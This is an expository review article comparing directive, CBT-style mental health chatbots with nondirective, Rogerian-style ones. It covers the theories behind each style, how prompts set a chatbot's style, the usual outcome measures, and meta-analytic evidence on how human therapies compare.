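# Directive and nondirective styles in mental health chatbots and their measured outcomes

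## What directive and nondirective mean in therapy and in a chatbot

Mental health chatbots talk with people about low mood, anxiety and everyday distress. Some, such as Woebot and Wysa, teach exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), a structured therapy in which people learn to test unhelpful thoughts and change what they do. Others, such as MYLO, mostly ask questions and let the user work out an answer. Psychotherapists were debating the same difference, which they called directiveness, in the 1940s.

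A chatbot is directive when it advises, teaches, sets tasks or challenges what the user believes. It is nondirective when it asks open questions, reflects back what the user wrote, and leaves topics, interpretations and solutions to the user. Both labels come from therapy between two people, where directive and nondirective sessions are very different.

### Two kinds of session

A CBT session follows a set order. The training transcript Beck Institute's *Abe Therapy Session #10* (2018) shows it with a role-played client, Abe, who is getting over a severe depression and has been out of steady work for two years. The therapist checks his mood, asks what went well that week and settles an agenda with him: the gap in his job applications, and a barbecue where he will meet his daughter's in-laws. They also go through his Action Plan, the things he agreed to do between sessions. (The older word,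 according to Beck Institute's *Abe Therapy Session 2* (2018), is homework.)

When the conversation turns to the barbecue, the therapist asks what Abe is afraid the in-laws will think. He says they will think he is lazy and irresponsible. The Carlat Report's *Think like a cognitive behavioral therapist* explains that this is known in CBT as an automatic thought, a belief, often below awareness, that can affect mood whether or not evidence supports it. The therapist asks for evidence on both sides. Abe has none; he just assumes that everybody thinks this about him. So she asks whether each of the people he has dealt with lately (a friend he telephoned, the man who gives him building work, and his children) thought so. Each time he says no. She admits that she cannot know about the in-laws, and turns to what he might do: mention the building work, stand up straight, smile, and change the subject.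 They rehearse the conversation twice, and he writes down the main points.

All this requires the therapist to manage the time. Judith Beck (2021), in *Problems in Structuring Sessions*, recommends gentle interruption and describes a client, Maria, whose previous therapist let her talk about whatever was on her mind. Beck asks whether that helped her get over her depression. It hadn't, and Maria hesitantly agrees to try an agenda. When Maria later says she feels restricted, Beck lets her talk freely for a few minutes at the start of the session, but moves her back toward the standard structure as soon as possible.

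Client-centred therapy, which the American psychologist Carl Rogers developed, has no agenda of this kind. In *Significant Aspects of Client-Centered Therapy*, Rogers (1946) says the therapist's job is to create an atmosphere in which the client can express any feeling, and to trust the client to do the rest. The main technique is reflection, in which the therapist restates the attitude the client has just expressed. Acceptance, in Rogers's sense, involves neither approval nor disapproval. He also says the therapist has to give up questioning, probing, blame, interpretation, advice, suggestion, persuasion and reassurance.

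Rogers's 1946 rules ban questions, which makes them stricter than most of what people now call nondirective. Open questions, which invite more than a yes or no, are standard in coaching and in nondirective chatbots, so a chatbot can be nondirective by current usage and still break Rogers's rules.

Even reflection can steer a client a little. In *Action, Dialogue & Discovery* (2019), Christine Padesky, who trains CBT therapists, tells them to be a "humble parrot" and repeat the client's exact words. If a client says "I had a tough week" and the therapist calls the week "challenging", the client has to stop and decide whether that is the right word, and may wonder whether the therapist thinks she cannot cope. This is a very small case of imposed framing, in which the helper replaces the person's account of a problem with their own without checking. Abe's session has a larger case, though it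 is borderline because the therapist puts her interpretation as a question. She asks whether his willingness to take an entry-level job shows that he is humble and has good values, and he replies, "I don't know if it means that or not but sounds good."

### Heron's six kinds of intervention

Whole therapies are too broad a basis for comparing chatbots, because one conversation can contain a reflection, a fact and a piece of advice. John Heron, a humanistic psychologist at the University of Surrey, devised a scheme that sorts individual remarks by what the helper intends. Primary Care Notebook's *Heron (types of intervention)* dates it to 1975. In *Rethinking directiveness in AI coaching chatbots*, Terblanche and Brown (2026) used the scheme to build two workplace coaching chatbots and gave some of the categories plainer names.

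| Kind of remark | Heron's name | What the helper is trying to do | Style |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prescribing | Prescriptive | Direct what the person does | Directive |
| Informing | Informative | Give knowledge or meaning | Directive |
| Confronting | Confronting | Make the person aware of a limiting belief or habit | Directive |
| Releasing | Cathartic | Help the person let out painful emotion | Nondirective |
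| Exploring | Catalytic | Draw out the person's own discoveries and solutions | Nondirective |
| Supporting | Supportive | Affirm the person's worth | Nondirective |

Heron did not rank the categories. According to *Book Review*, a review of his *Helping the Client* published by IAHIP, an Irish psychotherapists' association, he held that a remark's value depends on whether it suits the situation, and that the categories can overlap, since giving someone a fact can also confront them. His scheme differs from Rogers's approach on reassurance. If a chatbot tells a user she is coping well, Heron's scheme classes the remark as supportive and therefore nondirective, but Rogers would have called it reassurance and ruled it out.

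### Steering the content and steering the process

Heron's categories combine two kinds of directiveness. Content directiveness is steering what the person should think or do, as in "Email your tutor." Process directiveness is steering only where the person's attention goes, as in "Can you stay with that thought for a moment?" A helper can also be active without directing content. *The conceptual framework for the therapeutic approach used in phase 3 trials*, on MDMA-assisted therapy, gives the example of a therapist who leads a breathing exercise at the participant's request and leaves the content of the experience to the participant.

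Neither kind of steering has to involve pressure. *Toward systematic integration between self-determination theory and motivational interviewing* points out that people use "directive" both for coercing a client and for giving a client structure, such as information and skills. In its example, a client will probably feel pushed if a dietician lists the foods to avoid before asking what the client knows or wants, but will probably welcome the same list after asking for it.

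Client-centred therapy is low in directiveness on both content and process, while CBT, with its advice and homework, is high on both. Three other methods fall in between. These placements are judgements based on published descriptions, because nobody has measured the methods on a common scale.

Socratic questioning is the CBT practice of getting a client to examine a belief by asking about it. It is always highly directive about process, but how directive it is about content depends on whether the questioner already has an answer in mind. Macmillan's *Cognitive Therapies*, a textbook chapter, reprints a 1979 dialogue between Aaron Beck, the founder of cognitive therapy, and a student who gets depressed after failing a test. Beck asks whether everyone who failed became depressed enough to need treatment, then who decides how important the test was. He ends by stating the conclusion himself,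 that the meaning of the failure is what makes the student unhappy. His questions left the student little room to reach a different conclusion. Padesky argued in 1993 against using questions to change minds in this way and for using them to guide discovery. Her version has four stages: questions that gather information, empathic listening, a summary, and a closing question such as "What do you make of this?" It is much less directive about content, though the therapist still chooses which belief to examine.

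Motivational interviewing, a way of talking that strengthens a person's own reasons for changing, began with alcohol and drug problems. Rollnick and Miller (1995), in *What is motivational interviewing?*, defined it as "directive, client-centered". In the current edition of their textbook, Miller and Rollnick (2023), in *The Mind and Heart When Helping*, call it guiding, which they place between directing and following, and compare the helper to a guide a traveller hires in a new country. The method is fairly directive about process, because the helper keeps the conversation on change, but only low to moderately directive about content. The reasons have to come from the client and the helper offers advice sparingly, but in the typical case they describe, the helper starts out seeing a change that would benefit the client.

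The method of levels is the clearest case of high process and low content. *Care coordinator delivered Method of Levels therapy for people reporting first-episode psychosis* (Griffiths, Tai and colleagues, 2024) gives the practitioner two goals, which are to get the person talking freely about a problem and to ask about disruptions, such as a pause, a laugh or a change of posture, because they may mean that a background thought has surfaced. In the underlying theory, distress comes mostly from conflicts between a person's own goals, such as wanting company and wanting to avoid people to feel safe, and the person can resolve the conflict if attention stays on it long enough. The practitioner interrupts often but proposes no solution. A text chatbot cannot see posture, so MYLO picks out key terms in the user's message and builds its next question on them, as described in *An Artificial Therapist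 (Manage Your Life Online) to Support the Mental Health* (Wrightson-Hester, Anderson and colleagues, 2023).

### One message, three replies

Suppose a student types, "I failed my exam. I'm too stupid for this course and I'll never get anywhere." The invented replies below are about the same length.

| Style | Reply | Heron's categories |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Directive | "One exam can't tell you how clever you are. 'I'll never get anywhere' is fortune-telling, a common thinking error. Tonight, list three exams you've passed, and tomorrow email your tutor about a resit." | Informing, then confronting, then prescribing |
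| Socratic | "How have you done in your other exams on this course? And how does that fit with the idea that you're too stupid for it?" | Exploring, then confronting in the form of a question |
| Reflective | "You failed the exam, and it feels as if you're too stupid for the course and will never get anywhere. What's it like, carrying that around today?" | Releasing, then exploring |

The Socratic reply is close to the directive reply in content, because its second question is aimed at a belief that the chatbot already treats as doubtful. A researcher who counted question marks would still classify it as nondirective, since it contains only questions. Rogers in 1946 would have cut the question from the end of the reflective reply, and a method of levels practitioner might have asked only what goes through the student's mind at the word "never".

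The directive reply is also based on the assumption that the student wants to stay on the course. The student may want to, but never said so. The reflective reply would be more useful to a student who had been hoping for a reason to leave, but it would not help one who did not know that resits existed.

### How a chatbot gets its style

A scripted chatbot chooses among replies that people wrote in advance. Its designers usually arrange the replies in a decision tree, where the user selects the next branch by pressing a button or typing a phrase that the program recognises. The writers therefore set the style of each reply, and the chatbot cannot give advice that nobody wrote. This format suits teaching, because a lesson on thinking errors is much the same for everyone. It suits reflection less well, since a good reflection needs the user's own words. A program can paste fragments of the user's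 sentence into a template, as ELIZA did in the 1960s, but it does this without understanding them.

In a generative chatbot, a large language model writes each reply. Developers set its style in two main ways. The cheaper way is to write a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. The other is fine-tuning, which trains the model further on sample conversations or on people's ratings of its replies, so that the style becomes part of the model.

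A short section of a prompt can make a chatbot directive or nondirective. Terblanche and Brown gave two coaching chatbots the same instructions except for one section, which made up 8% of the prompt's words. The directive chatbot's section drew on sample behaviours such as recommending an approach, advising what action to take and suggesting homework. The nondirective chatbot's section drew on samples such as asking open questions and letting people find their own answers. Eight experienced coaches tried both chatbots, and all agreed that the difference was clear.

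The two chatbots differed mostly in content, though. Both took every user through the same four stages (goal, reality, options, and what the person will do), so the "nondirective" one was still quite directive about process. The lists of sample behaviours also overlap a little. The directive list includes helping people to state how they currently understand an issue, which sounds like exploring, and the nondirective list includes pointing out that they could look at the issue differently, which is a mild form of confronting.

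A prompt also cannot guarantee a chatbot's style. *Building a deeply AI over a substrate you cannot retrain* describes a companion chatbot that borrows from the method of levels. The system prompt uses the method to shape the chatbot's voice, but no check in the code enforces it while the program runs. General chatbots such as ChatGPT mostly answer what people ask, which Terblanche and Brown class as directive, so a nondirective prompt probably has to counteract the model's training. Transcripts are therefore better evidence than prompts of the style users received.

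### Measures and comparison groups

Most of the evidence on distress comes from two short questionnaires, the PHQ-9 and the GAD-7. On the PHQ-9, people report how often in the past two weeks they have had each of nine symptoms of depression. The GAD-7 does the same for seven symptoms of anxiety. Each item scores 0 to 3. Wrightson-Hester and colleagues give the usual bands for the total. On the PHQ-9, 0–4 means minimal depression, 5–9 mild, 10–14 moderate, 15–19 moderately severe and 20–27 severe. On the GAD-7, 0–4 means minimal anxiety, 5–9 mild, 10–14 moderate and 15–21 severe. Clinicians commonly use 10 on either scale as the cut-off for further assessment. A user who drops from 10 to 9 crosses that cut-off but may feel no different, so average change is more informative than the share of people who cross it.

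Studies also use these scales to decide who may take part. Wrightson-Hester and colleagues excluded anyone who scored in the severe range on the PHQ-9 or reported frequent suicidal thoughts. This is a sensible precaution, but we can learn little from such a group about the people who are most unwell.

The Working Alliance Inventory measures three parts of the relationship between helper and client: agreement on goals, agreement on the tasks that will reach them, and the bond, meaning trust and respect. Researchers adapt it for chatbots by replacing "therapist" or "coach" with "chatbot". A high score means users felt they were working well with the program, even if their distress has not fallen.

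To compare results across different scales, researchers convert them to an effect size, *d*, which is the difference between two group means divided by their pooled standard deviation:

*d* = (M₁ − M₂) / SDₚ, where SDₚ = √{[(n₁ − 1)SD₁² + (n₂ − 1)SD₂²] / (n₁ + n₂ − 2)}

Here M is a group's mean, SD its standard deviation and n the number of people in it. For example, Terblanche and Brown scored the goal part of the alliance questionnaire on a scale of 1 to 5. The 79 users of the directive chatbot averaged 4.03 (SD 0.57), and the 79 users of the nondirective one averaged 3.63 (SD 0.76). Dividing the difference of 0.40 by the pooled standard deviation of 0.67 gives a *d* of about 0.60. (Terblanche and Brown report 0.59, presumably from unrounded numbers.) By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The sign of *d* depends on which group's mean the researchers subtract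 from the other's, and on a symptom scale a lower score is better. Some studies also report an effect size for the before-to-after change within a single group, which includes any recovery that would have happened anyway.

A control group helps separate that recovery from the chatbot's effect. In some studies, the control group is a waiting list of people who get the chatbot only after the study ends. They have the same ups and downs as the chatbot group, so if the chatbot group improves more, being given the chatbot helped. The comparison cannot show whether the gain came from the exercises, the expectation of getting better, or having something to do about the problem each day. It may also overstate the chatbot's benefit, because people who know that help is coming sometimes put off looking for it elsewhere.

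An active control group gets some other plausible help, such as a self-help booklet, a mood diary or a different chatbot. If the chatbot group still does better, expectation and attention are less likely to be the whole explanation. If the groups do equally well, both kinds of help may have worked, or neither, and only a third group on a waiting list could show which. For a comparison of styles, the most informative active control is a version of the same chatbot that differs only in how much it steers the user, with participants randomly assigned between the two.

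## Why each style is expected to help or to harm

Beck thought distressed people lack an accurate view of events and a way of checking it, while Rogers thought they lack a relationship safe enough for them to use abilities they already have. Most expectations about directive and nondirective chatbots come from one of these accounts, although later theories of learning and motivation complicate both.

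### Beck's case for testing beliefs

Aaron Beck started out as a psychoanalyst, when psychoanalysts thought depression was hostility turned inward. In *Cognitive Therapy of Depression*, Beck, Rush and colleagues (2024) recount that he looked for this hostility in his depressed patients' dreams and found less of it than in other patients' dreams. The depressed patients' dreams had the same themes of loss and defeat that they talked about when awake. He concluded that they believed what they said about themselves, and that these beliefs were the problem.

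In Beck's theory, a depressed person's beliefs tend to produce their own evidence. A man who thinks he is incompetent doesn't apply for jobs he wants. He stays unemployed, feels sad about it, and takes his unemployment as proof that he is incompetent. The therapist breaks this loop by getting the patient to test the belief. For example, a patient hasn't had a phone call from her friends in a few days and concludes that they no longer like her. She first considers other explanations, then phones a friend and suggests meeting. If the friend agrees, she has evidence against the belief from a test she ran herself. Beck and colleagues consider such evidence more powerful than anything a therapist could tell her.

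John Rush, one of Beck's co-authors, calls cognitive therapy "active, directive, time-limited, structured" in *Cognitive Therapy* (2016). Depressed people often struggle to concentrate, so the therapist organises the session until they can do it themselves. Beck and colleagues argue that a passive therapist lets patients sink further into negative preoccupations. They also want to make the therapist "obsolete" by teaching patients to do everything the therapist does, and they cite research in which the patients best able to use the skills alone had the lowest risk of relapse. If they are right, a CBT chatbot should reduce distress most in users who learn the technique, and those users should stay better after they stop using it.

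Researchers still dispute whether changed thoughts cause recovery in cognitive behavioural therapy, according to *How Are People Undergoing Dialysis Expected to Benefit From Cognitive Behavioural Therapy?*. Even those who think so disagree about what changes. *On the Road to Personalized Psychotherapy* describes one model in which therapy alters the underlying beliefs, and another in which it only deactivates them for a while and leaves the person just as vulnerable. Or patients may keep the old beliefs but learn to offset them. A symptom score at the end of a four-week trial can't show which of these models is right. A follow-up some months after people stop using the chatbot could at least provide evidence against the temporary deactivation model.

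### Why novices may need guidance

Cognitive load theory supports directiveness for a different reason, which is that working memory, the part of the mind that handles current thoughts, has limited capacity. *Why Minimal Guidance During Instruction Does Not Work* (Kirschner, Sweller and Clark, 2006) puts that capacity at about seven new items, or perhaps only four, and suggests that people may be able to process just two or three at once. Someone who has to search for a solution uses that capacity on the search and has little left for learning the method. Algebra students, for example, learned more from studying worked solutions than from solving the same problems themselves.

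A chatbot's version of a worked solution might be a completed thought record, which shows a situation, the thought it set off, the evidence for and against that thought, and a fairer conclusion. A user who has never seen a thought record is unlikely to produce one when asked "What do you make of that?"

The advantage of guidance shrinks as people learn, and eventually reverses, because an expert gains nothing from reading steps she already knows. So the theory supports a chatbot that explains thinking errors heavily at first and then withdraws as the user learns. In a reply to Kirschner and colleagues, van Gog and Paas agreed that novices need guidance but disputed that problem-based learning withholds it, since a teacher can adjust the amount. Similarly, a mostly nondirective chatbot could still offer a worked example when a user gets stuck.

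Terblanche and Brown apply cognitive load theory to coaching. The theory probably also applies to skills such as breaking a task into steps, but it applies less well to interpretation. An algebra teacher knows the answer to a problem, whereas there is no known correct answer to whether a student should stay on her course. The student may be new to testing her thoughts, but she knows far more about her life than the chatbot does.

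Kirschner and colleagues report that less able learners who chose a less guided version of a course tended to like it even though they learned less. More able learners who chose a highly structured version also liked it but did worse. If chatbot users are similar, their satisfaction ratings may not show which style helps them.

### Rogers's case for trusting the client

Rogers thought the expert's guidance was mostly unnecessary. In his 1946 lecture, he claimed that clients know which concerns they are ready to explore, stop before a subject becomes unbearable, reach truer insights than anyone could give them, and know when therapy is finished. He described a regular sequence in which people express feelings, then gain insight, then choose new ways of acting. One of his examples is a young woman, unhappy in her dormitory, who needed only three interviews to see that she was being childish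 and dependent and start changing.

He was just as blunt about colleagues who trusted clients only up to a point, comparing them to a mother who believes her adolescent can make his own decisions as long as she approves of them. But he also quoted a minister learning the method, whose clients kept asking for a hint about what to do next. The minister wondered whether it was right to leave them helpless when he could show them a way out. He came to think that the answer depended on whether he really believed people could work things out for themselves, but a helper's belief doesn't tell us which clients will manage.

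In 1957, in *The Necessary and Sufficient Conditions of Therapeutic Personality Change*, Rogers reduced his theory to six conditions:

1. Two people are in psychological contact.
2. The client is incongruent, meaning that their experience doesn't fit their picture of themselves, and is vulnerable or anxious.
3. The therapist is congruent, or genuine, in the relationship.
4. The therapist feels unconditional positive regard for the client.
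5. The therapist understands the client's point of view from the inside and tries to convey this.
6. The client perceives the regard and the understanding, at least slightly.

Rogers argued that the client will change if these conditions hold for long enough, and that nothing else is required. None of the conditions rules out advice, so a warm chatbot that sets homework might meet them as well as one that only reflects back what the user says. An experiment comparing a friendly nondirective chatbot with a brisk directive one would therefore mostly test the effect of friendliness.

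Rogers's list also poses a problem for chatbots of either style, because conditions 3 to 5 concern what the therapist is and feels. If those conditions are necessary and a program feels nothing, a chatbot cannot produce the change Rogers had in mind, however skilfully it reflects the client's words. If only the client's perception matters, a chatbot could succeed by seeming to understand. Any benefit from a reflective chatbot would therefore support a looser version of the theory than the one Rogers stated.

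### Autonomy and felt pressure

Self-determination theory, developed by the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan, holds that people do well when their surroundings meet three needs: relatedness, competence and autonomy. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (Huang, Stodolska and Sultana, 2026) uses these needs to sort what Reddit users say they get from chatbots into companionship (relatedness), coping strategies (competence), and reflection on moral or spiritual questions (autonomy). Autonomy in this theory means endorsing what one does, and a person can fully endorse a plan that someone else suggested. The need for autonomy therefore doesn't rule out directive advice, although people often cite it in favour of nondirectiveness, and the need for competence even favours teaching. The theory predicts harm from pressure, not from directiveness in general.

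Reactance theory, which Jack Brehm proposed in 1966, predicts that people who feel a threat to their freedom to choose become motivated to restore it, often by doing or believing the opposite of what someone is urging. A user who reads "that's a thinking error" may come up with more reasons why it isn't. Beck and colleagues also warn that patients can experience a challenge as a personal attack and hold the belief more firmly afterwards, and they advise curiosity and joint testing instead of debate. Supporters of both styles therefore agree that arguing is a bad idea. They disagree about whether a chatbot can question a belief without seeming to argue, and that will depend on the user as well as the wording.

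*Informing Robot Wellbeing Coach Design through Longitudinal Analysis of Human-AI Dialogue* (Shah, Lalwani and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough idea of how much pressure people feel from a chatbot's suggestions. The researchers coded a week of messages between 38 university students and a language-model coach that asked open questions and suggested strategies. Thirty students accepted at least one suggestion unchanged, and the same number negotiated at least once, for instance by saying that a 9pm deadline put them under pressure. Negotiation made up 5.8% of the students' messages and plain acceptance 4.9%. These students seem to have treated suggestions as negotiable, but they were volunteers, none scored 15 or more on the PHQ-9, and they mostly discussed everyday goals. People may find it harder to challenge a chatbot's interpretation of their childhood than to negotiate a workout target.

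### Two routes to dependence

The worry that helpers encourage dependence is older than chatbots. Caracena (1963), in *Verbal Reinforcement of Client Dependency in the Initial Stage of Psychotherapy*, studied client dependence as an effect of how therapists respond in the first hours of treatment. Directive and nondirective styles could each plausibly encourage dependence, but in different ways.

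Advice could make users rely on the chatbot as an authority. A student asks whether to email her tutor, gets a sensible answer, and next week asks whether to email her landlord. She never practises deciding, and each good answer gives her another reason to ask. Listening could instead make users rely on the chatbot for comfort. The same student tells a reflective chatbot about her day every night and feels better for an hour, but learns nothing she could use without the chatbot. The attractions that Huang and colleagues list, including constant availability, no judgement, and none of the obligations of confiding in a friend, do not fade as the user recovers.

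Beck would reply to the first worry that his therapy teaches people to leave. That is fair for CBT as he described it, but "directive" can mean either teaching a method or supplying an answer. A chatbot that shows the student how to weigh up a decision may reduce her need for it, while one that makes the decision for her may increase that need. Kirschner and colleagues quote a textbook warning from the opposing side of their debate that too much guidance can produce good performance during practice but poorer performance later. Rogers would reply to the second worry that clients know when they have finished. But his clients had only an hour a week with a therapist, who would eventually need that hour for someone else.

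A fair test of whether people depend on a chatbot would be to take it away for a while and see how they manage. Login counts are not enough, because someone who opens an app daily to do a breathing exercise may be coping well, while someone who opens it twice a month may do so before every important decision.

### Harm from advice and harm from acceptance

A directive chatbot does harm mainly by giving advice that is wrong, or that suits most people but not the user it is talking to. For example, Beck and colleagues advise in their manual against starting with thought-testing when depression has severely slowed a patient down, because introspection can worsen the patient's rumination. They recommend small scheduled activities first. A therapist can see that a patient is moving and speaking slowly, but a chatbot that gives every new user a thought record can't, and may give the wrong exercise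 to the people who are most unwell.

A nondirective chatbot is more likely to do harm by omission, such as by not mentioning that a symptom needs a doctor. It may also seem to agree with what the user says. A user who types that her flatmates are plotting against her, and reads back "They're plotting against you, and you feel frightened", could easily take this as confirmation, even though reflection isn't meant as approval. Huang and colleagues found a tension between validation and delusion, among others, in the Reddit discussions.

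Beck expects a depressed person to ruminate when nobody interrupts their train of thought, whereas Rogers expects exploration to move forward by itself. The method of levels, which is based on perceptual control theory, is partly consistent with each view because it relies on both sustained attention and frequent interruption. In Shah and colleagues' sample, only five of the 38 students ruminated, but the coach kept steering the conversation towards goals, so the result is little evidence of what would happen with a purely reflective chatbot.

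### Does a nondirective helper impose nothing?

A directive chatbot that tells a student she is "fortune-telling" imposes its own framing on her account. A chatbot that only repeats her words seems to avoid this problem. Charles Truax, a psychologist who had worked with Rogers, tested that assumption on Rogers himself.

In *Reinforcement and Nonreinforcement in Rogerian Psychotherapy* (1966), Truax analysed recorded excerpts from one long and successful therapy that Rogers had conducted. Raters scored what the client said on nine qualities, including insight, ambiguity, anxiety, and how far the client's style of expression resembled Rogers's. They also scored Rogers's replies for empathy, warmth and directiveness. For five of the nine qualities, Rogers's scores depended on what the client had just said, which would not have happened if he had accepted everything equally. He responded more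 favourably to insight, for example, and less favourably to ambiguity. Four of those five qualities then changed over the course of therapy in the direction he had favoured, while three of the other four showed no such change.

Truax read this as reinforcement, the process by which a reward makes behaviour more frequent, with Rogers's warmth as the reward. The evidence is correlational and comes from one client. Some of the findings could have arisen without reinforcement, since insight ought to increase in any therapy that works and a therapist can hardly show precise empathy for a remark he can't follow. But the client also came to talk more like Rogers, which is harder to explain without reinforcement because there is no obvious reason why recovery should have that effect.

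Rogers had given part of the client-centred reply twenty years earlier. He admitted that his early published cases contained "subtle directiveness", but said that he and his colleagues had gradually dropped it and that the method was not a covert way of guiding people. On this view, nondirectiveness is a sincere intention to follow the client, and some influence is bound to remain because a therapist is a person with reactions. That is a good defence against a charge of manipulation, but it doesn't answer Truax's point, which was about the effect on the client rather than the therapist's motive. Client-centred therapists later put less weight on the term "nondirective". Lietaer, in *La evolucion historica del paradigma de Carl Rogers*, traces a shift from a nondirective approach to one oriented towards the client's experience.

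Rogers's defence is weaker for a language model, because it depends on the therapist's attitude. Suppose a user writes that she failed an exam, that her mother isn't speaking to her and that she hasn't slept. A chatbot that reflects only the exam has chosen the topic. That choice comes from its training and its prompt, and if the training rewarded replies that raters liked, the chatbot may favour whatever raters found easy to sympathise with. Summaries select even more, because every summary leaves something out. In Terblanche and Brown's sample conversation, the nondirective chatbot summarises what the user has said before asking its question. A user may not notice the selection because the words are her own, whereas she can see a piece of advice and reject it.

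With chatbots, researchers can study the selection far more thoroughly than Truax could. They can send a model the same message a thousand times and count how often it reflects each part. They can also randomly assign users to get a reflection about the exam or one about the mother, then ask each group a week later what the problem is. If the two groups give different accounts, reflection imposes a framing too.

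### Predictions

The theories differ most clearly on the four outcomes below. The predictions in both columns could be partly right, since one style may suit some users and not others.

| Outcome | Prediction that favours the directive style | Prediction that favours the nondirective style | Useful test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Distress | Users learn a skill, improve more, and stay better after they stop | Users improve at least as much, especially those who dislike being told what to do | PHQ-9 and GAD-7 scores at the end and months later |
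| Dependence | Users of a listening chatbot keep returning for comfort, while those who learned a skill leave | Users of an advising chatbot bring it more and more decisions, while others decide for themselves | How people cope and decide during a break from the chatbot |
| Harm | Acceptance leaves false beliefs and rumination in place | Advice is wrong for the person, or a challenge hardens the belief | Worsening and adverse events in each group, with transcripts |
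| Imposed framing | Users can see and reject an open suggestion, but not a selective reflection | Users adopt the chatbot's labels less often when it keeps to their words | Users' own accounts of the problem before and after |

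## What research on human therapists found

Researchers have compared nondirective therapy with CBT and other structured therapies in dozens of randomised trials, mostly for depression. On average, the structured therapies have slightly better outcomes, but some of that difference comes from how researchers set up the nondirective group.

Most of the figures below come from meta-analyses, which pool many trials into one average. They are given as Hedges' *g*, which is *d* with a correction for small samples. A negative *g* here means people who had nondirective therapy did worse than the comparison group. The 95% confidence interval is the range of values that fit the data reasonably well. If it includes zero, the trials don't rule out that the two treatments work equally well.

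### CBT and nondirective therapy for depression

*The efficacy of non-directive supportive therapy for adult depression* (Cuijpers, Driessen and colleagues, 2012) pooled 31 studies of therapy in which the therapist mainly listens and supports. This therapy was clearly better than a waiting list or usual care (*g* = 0.58) and slightly worse than other therapies (*g* = −0.20). The gap with other therapies disappeared after adjustment for researcher allegiance, meaning the researchers' prior belief in one of the treatments. *Non-directive supportive therapy for depression* (2024) repeated the analysis with 48 trials and 5,075 people and found nearly the same average effects.

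"Supportive therapy" in these trials doesn't always mean Rogers's method. In *Comparing Bona Fide Psychotherapies of Depression in Adults with Two Meta-Analytical Approaches*, Braun, Gregor and Tran (2013) looked separately at the versions that referred to him. They pooled 53 trials with 3,965 patients and included only "bona fide" therapies, in which a trained therapist met patients face to face, adapted the treatment to them and worked from a recognisable psychological approach. Patients in Rogerian therapy rated themselves as more depressed at the end than patients in the other therapies did. Adjusting for studies that seemed to be missing from the published record halved that gap, and it was no longer statistically significant. Rogerian patients also had lower odds of remission (odds ratio 0.61, interval 0.43 to 0.88), and the same adjustment did not change that result.

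Those results compare Rogerian therapy with all the other therapies combined. When Braun and colleagues compared CBT directly with supportive therapies of all kinds, they found almost no difference, and at follow-up no therapy differed significantly from the rest. Patients were somewhat less likely to complete Beck's form of CBT than the other treatments (odds ratio 0.77, interval 0.61 to 0.97).

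*The efficacy of individual humanistic-experiential therapies for the treatment of depression* (Duffy, Simmonds-Buckley and colleagues, 2023) covered a wider group of therapies, including client-centred therapy and the more active approaches that developed from it. Its 17 trials suggest that these therapies have a small disadvantage, which is clearer at follow-up, on average ten months later, than at the end of treatment. The figures in the table exclude trials that compared two humanistic therapies, since those can't show how the group compares with other treatments. With those trials included, the gaps are −0.09 and −0.12, and neither is significant.

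| Source | Comparison | *g* (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *Non-directive supportive therapy for depression* | Supportive therapy against control conditions | 0.53 (0.34 to 0.72) |
| *Non-directive supportive therapy for depression* | Supportive therapy against other therapies | −0.21 (−0.31 to −0.11) |
| Braun and colleagues | Rogerian therapy against other therapies, patients' ratings | −0.26 (−0.49 to −0.02) |
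| Braun and colleagues | The same, adjusted for missing studies | −0.13 (−0.35 to 0.08) |
| Braun and colleagues | Supportive therapies against CBT, patients' ratings | −0.05 (−0.21 to 0.12) |
| Duffy and colleagues | Humanistic therapies against other treatments, end of treatment | −0.12 (−0.28 to 0.03) |
| Duffy and colleagues | The same, at follow-up | −0.21 (−0.35 to −0.07) |

These gaps are small. If PHQ-9 scores in a group have a standard deviation of 6.5, a *g* of −0.21 is about 1.4 points on the 27-point scale. *Comparative Efficacy of Seven Psychotherapeutic Interventions for Patients with Depression*, which combined 198 studies, found that the therapies differed from one another by at most 0.30, while each outperformed a waiting list by at least 0.62.

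### How a weak comparison group creates a difference

A trial can favour CBT without any misconduct if it compares a good version of CBT with a poor version of supportive therapy. Suppose a team has developed a CBT programme and wants to show that its techniques help more than friendly attention alone. The team sets up a comparison group that gets only the attention, and calls this supportive therapy. The developers train and supervise the CBT therapists and give them a detailed manual. The supportive therapists get a short description that mostly lists what they mustn't do. When a patient asks them how to get out of bed in the morning, they can sympathise but can't suggest anything, and they have no theory to offer about why sympathy should help. The team publishes if CBT does better, but otherwise the results may never appear.

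*Non-directive supportive therapy for depression* calls such a comparison group "intent-to-fail", and its results are consistent with that description. In the 14 comparisons where supportive therapy wasn't the control group, the gap was −0.05 (−0.17 to 0.07). The overall average was −0.21, so the other 35 comparisons must average about −0.27 if all count equally. Duffy and colleagues found a similar pattern, with a gap of −0.23 where the humanistic therapy was the control and −0.03 where it wasn't, although this difference could be due to chance. In their analysis, researcher allegiance accounted for about 40% of the variation between trials.

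Schünemann, Jansen and colleagues (2025), in *Allegiance and Treatment Quality as Moderators of the Comparative Effectiveness of Psychotherapy*, re-examined 50 studies that a German scientific board had used when it decided that humanistic therapy was not evidence-based. In most of the studies the researchers had no allegiance to the humanistic therapy, and only about half of the humanistic treatments were bona fide. Schünemann and colleagues expected both factors to predict the gap in symptoms, but neither did so significantly at the end of treatment. Allegiance did predict the gap at follow-up, when it was about 0.37 in studies with an allegiance against humanistic therapy and 0.16 in the others (*p* = .044).

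One borderline result among dozens of tests is weak evidence, but the estimate for the end of treatment was nearly as large and in the same direction, so the study may have been too small to detect the effect reliably. Schünemann and colleagues also found that nondirective therapy's disadvantage was larger when it was compared with CBT, and much larger in studies of anxiety disorders (roughly 0.56, against 0.16 elsewhere). Nondirective therapy may therefore be less effective for anxiety than the depression results suggest.

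*A systematic appraisal of allegiance effect in randomized controlled trials of psychotherapy* (Dragioti, Dimoliatis and colleagues, 2015) examined 240 trials and found that the odds ratio in favour of a therapy was 1.31 times as large when its advocates ran the trial (interval 1.03 to 1.66). It was 2.39 times as large when the developer had also trained or supervised the therapists. The paper found no clear effect in trials of CBT, or in trials where someone checked that therapists delivered the treatment as intended. This suggests that much of the bias comes from loosely controlled delivery. However, the paper included only trials that compared a therapy with a control such as a waiting list or usual care, so its ratios don't measure how much allegiance widens the gap between CBT and nondirective therapy.

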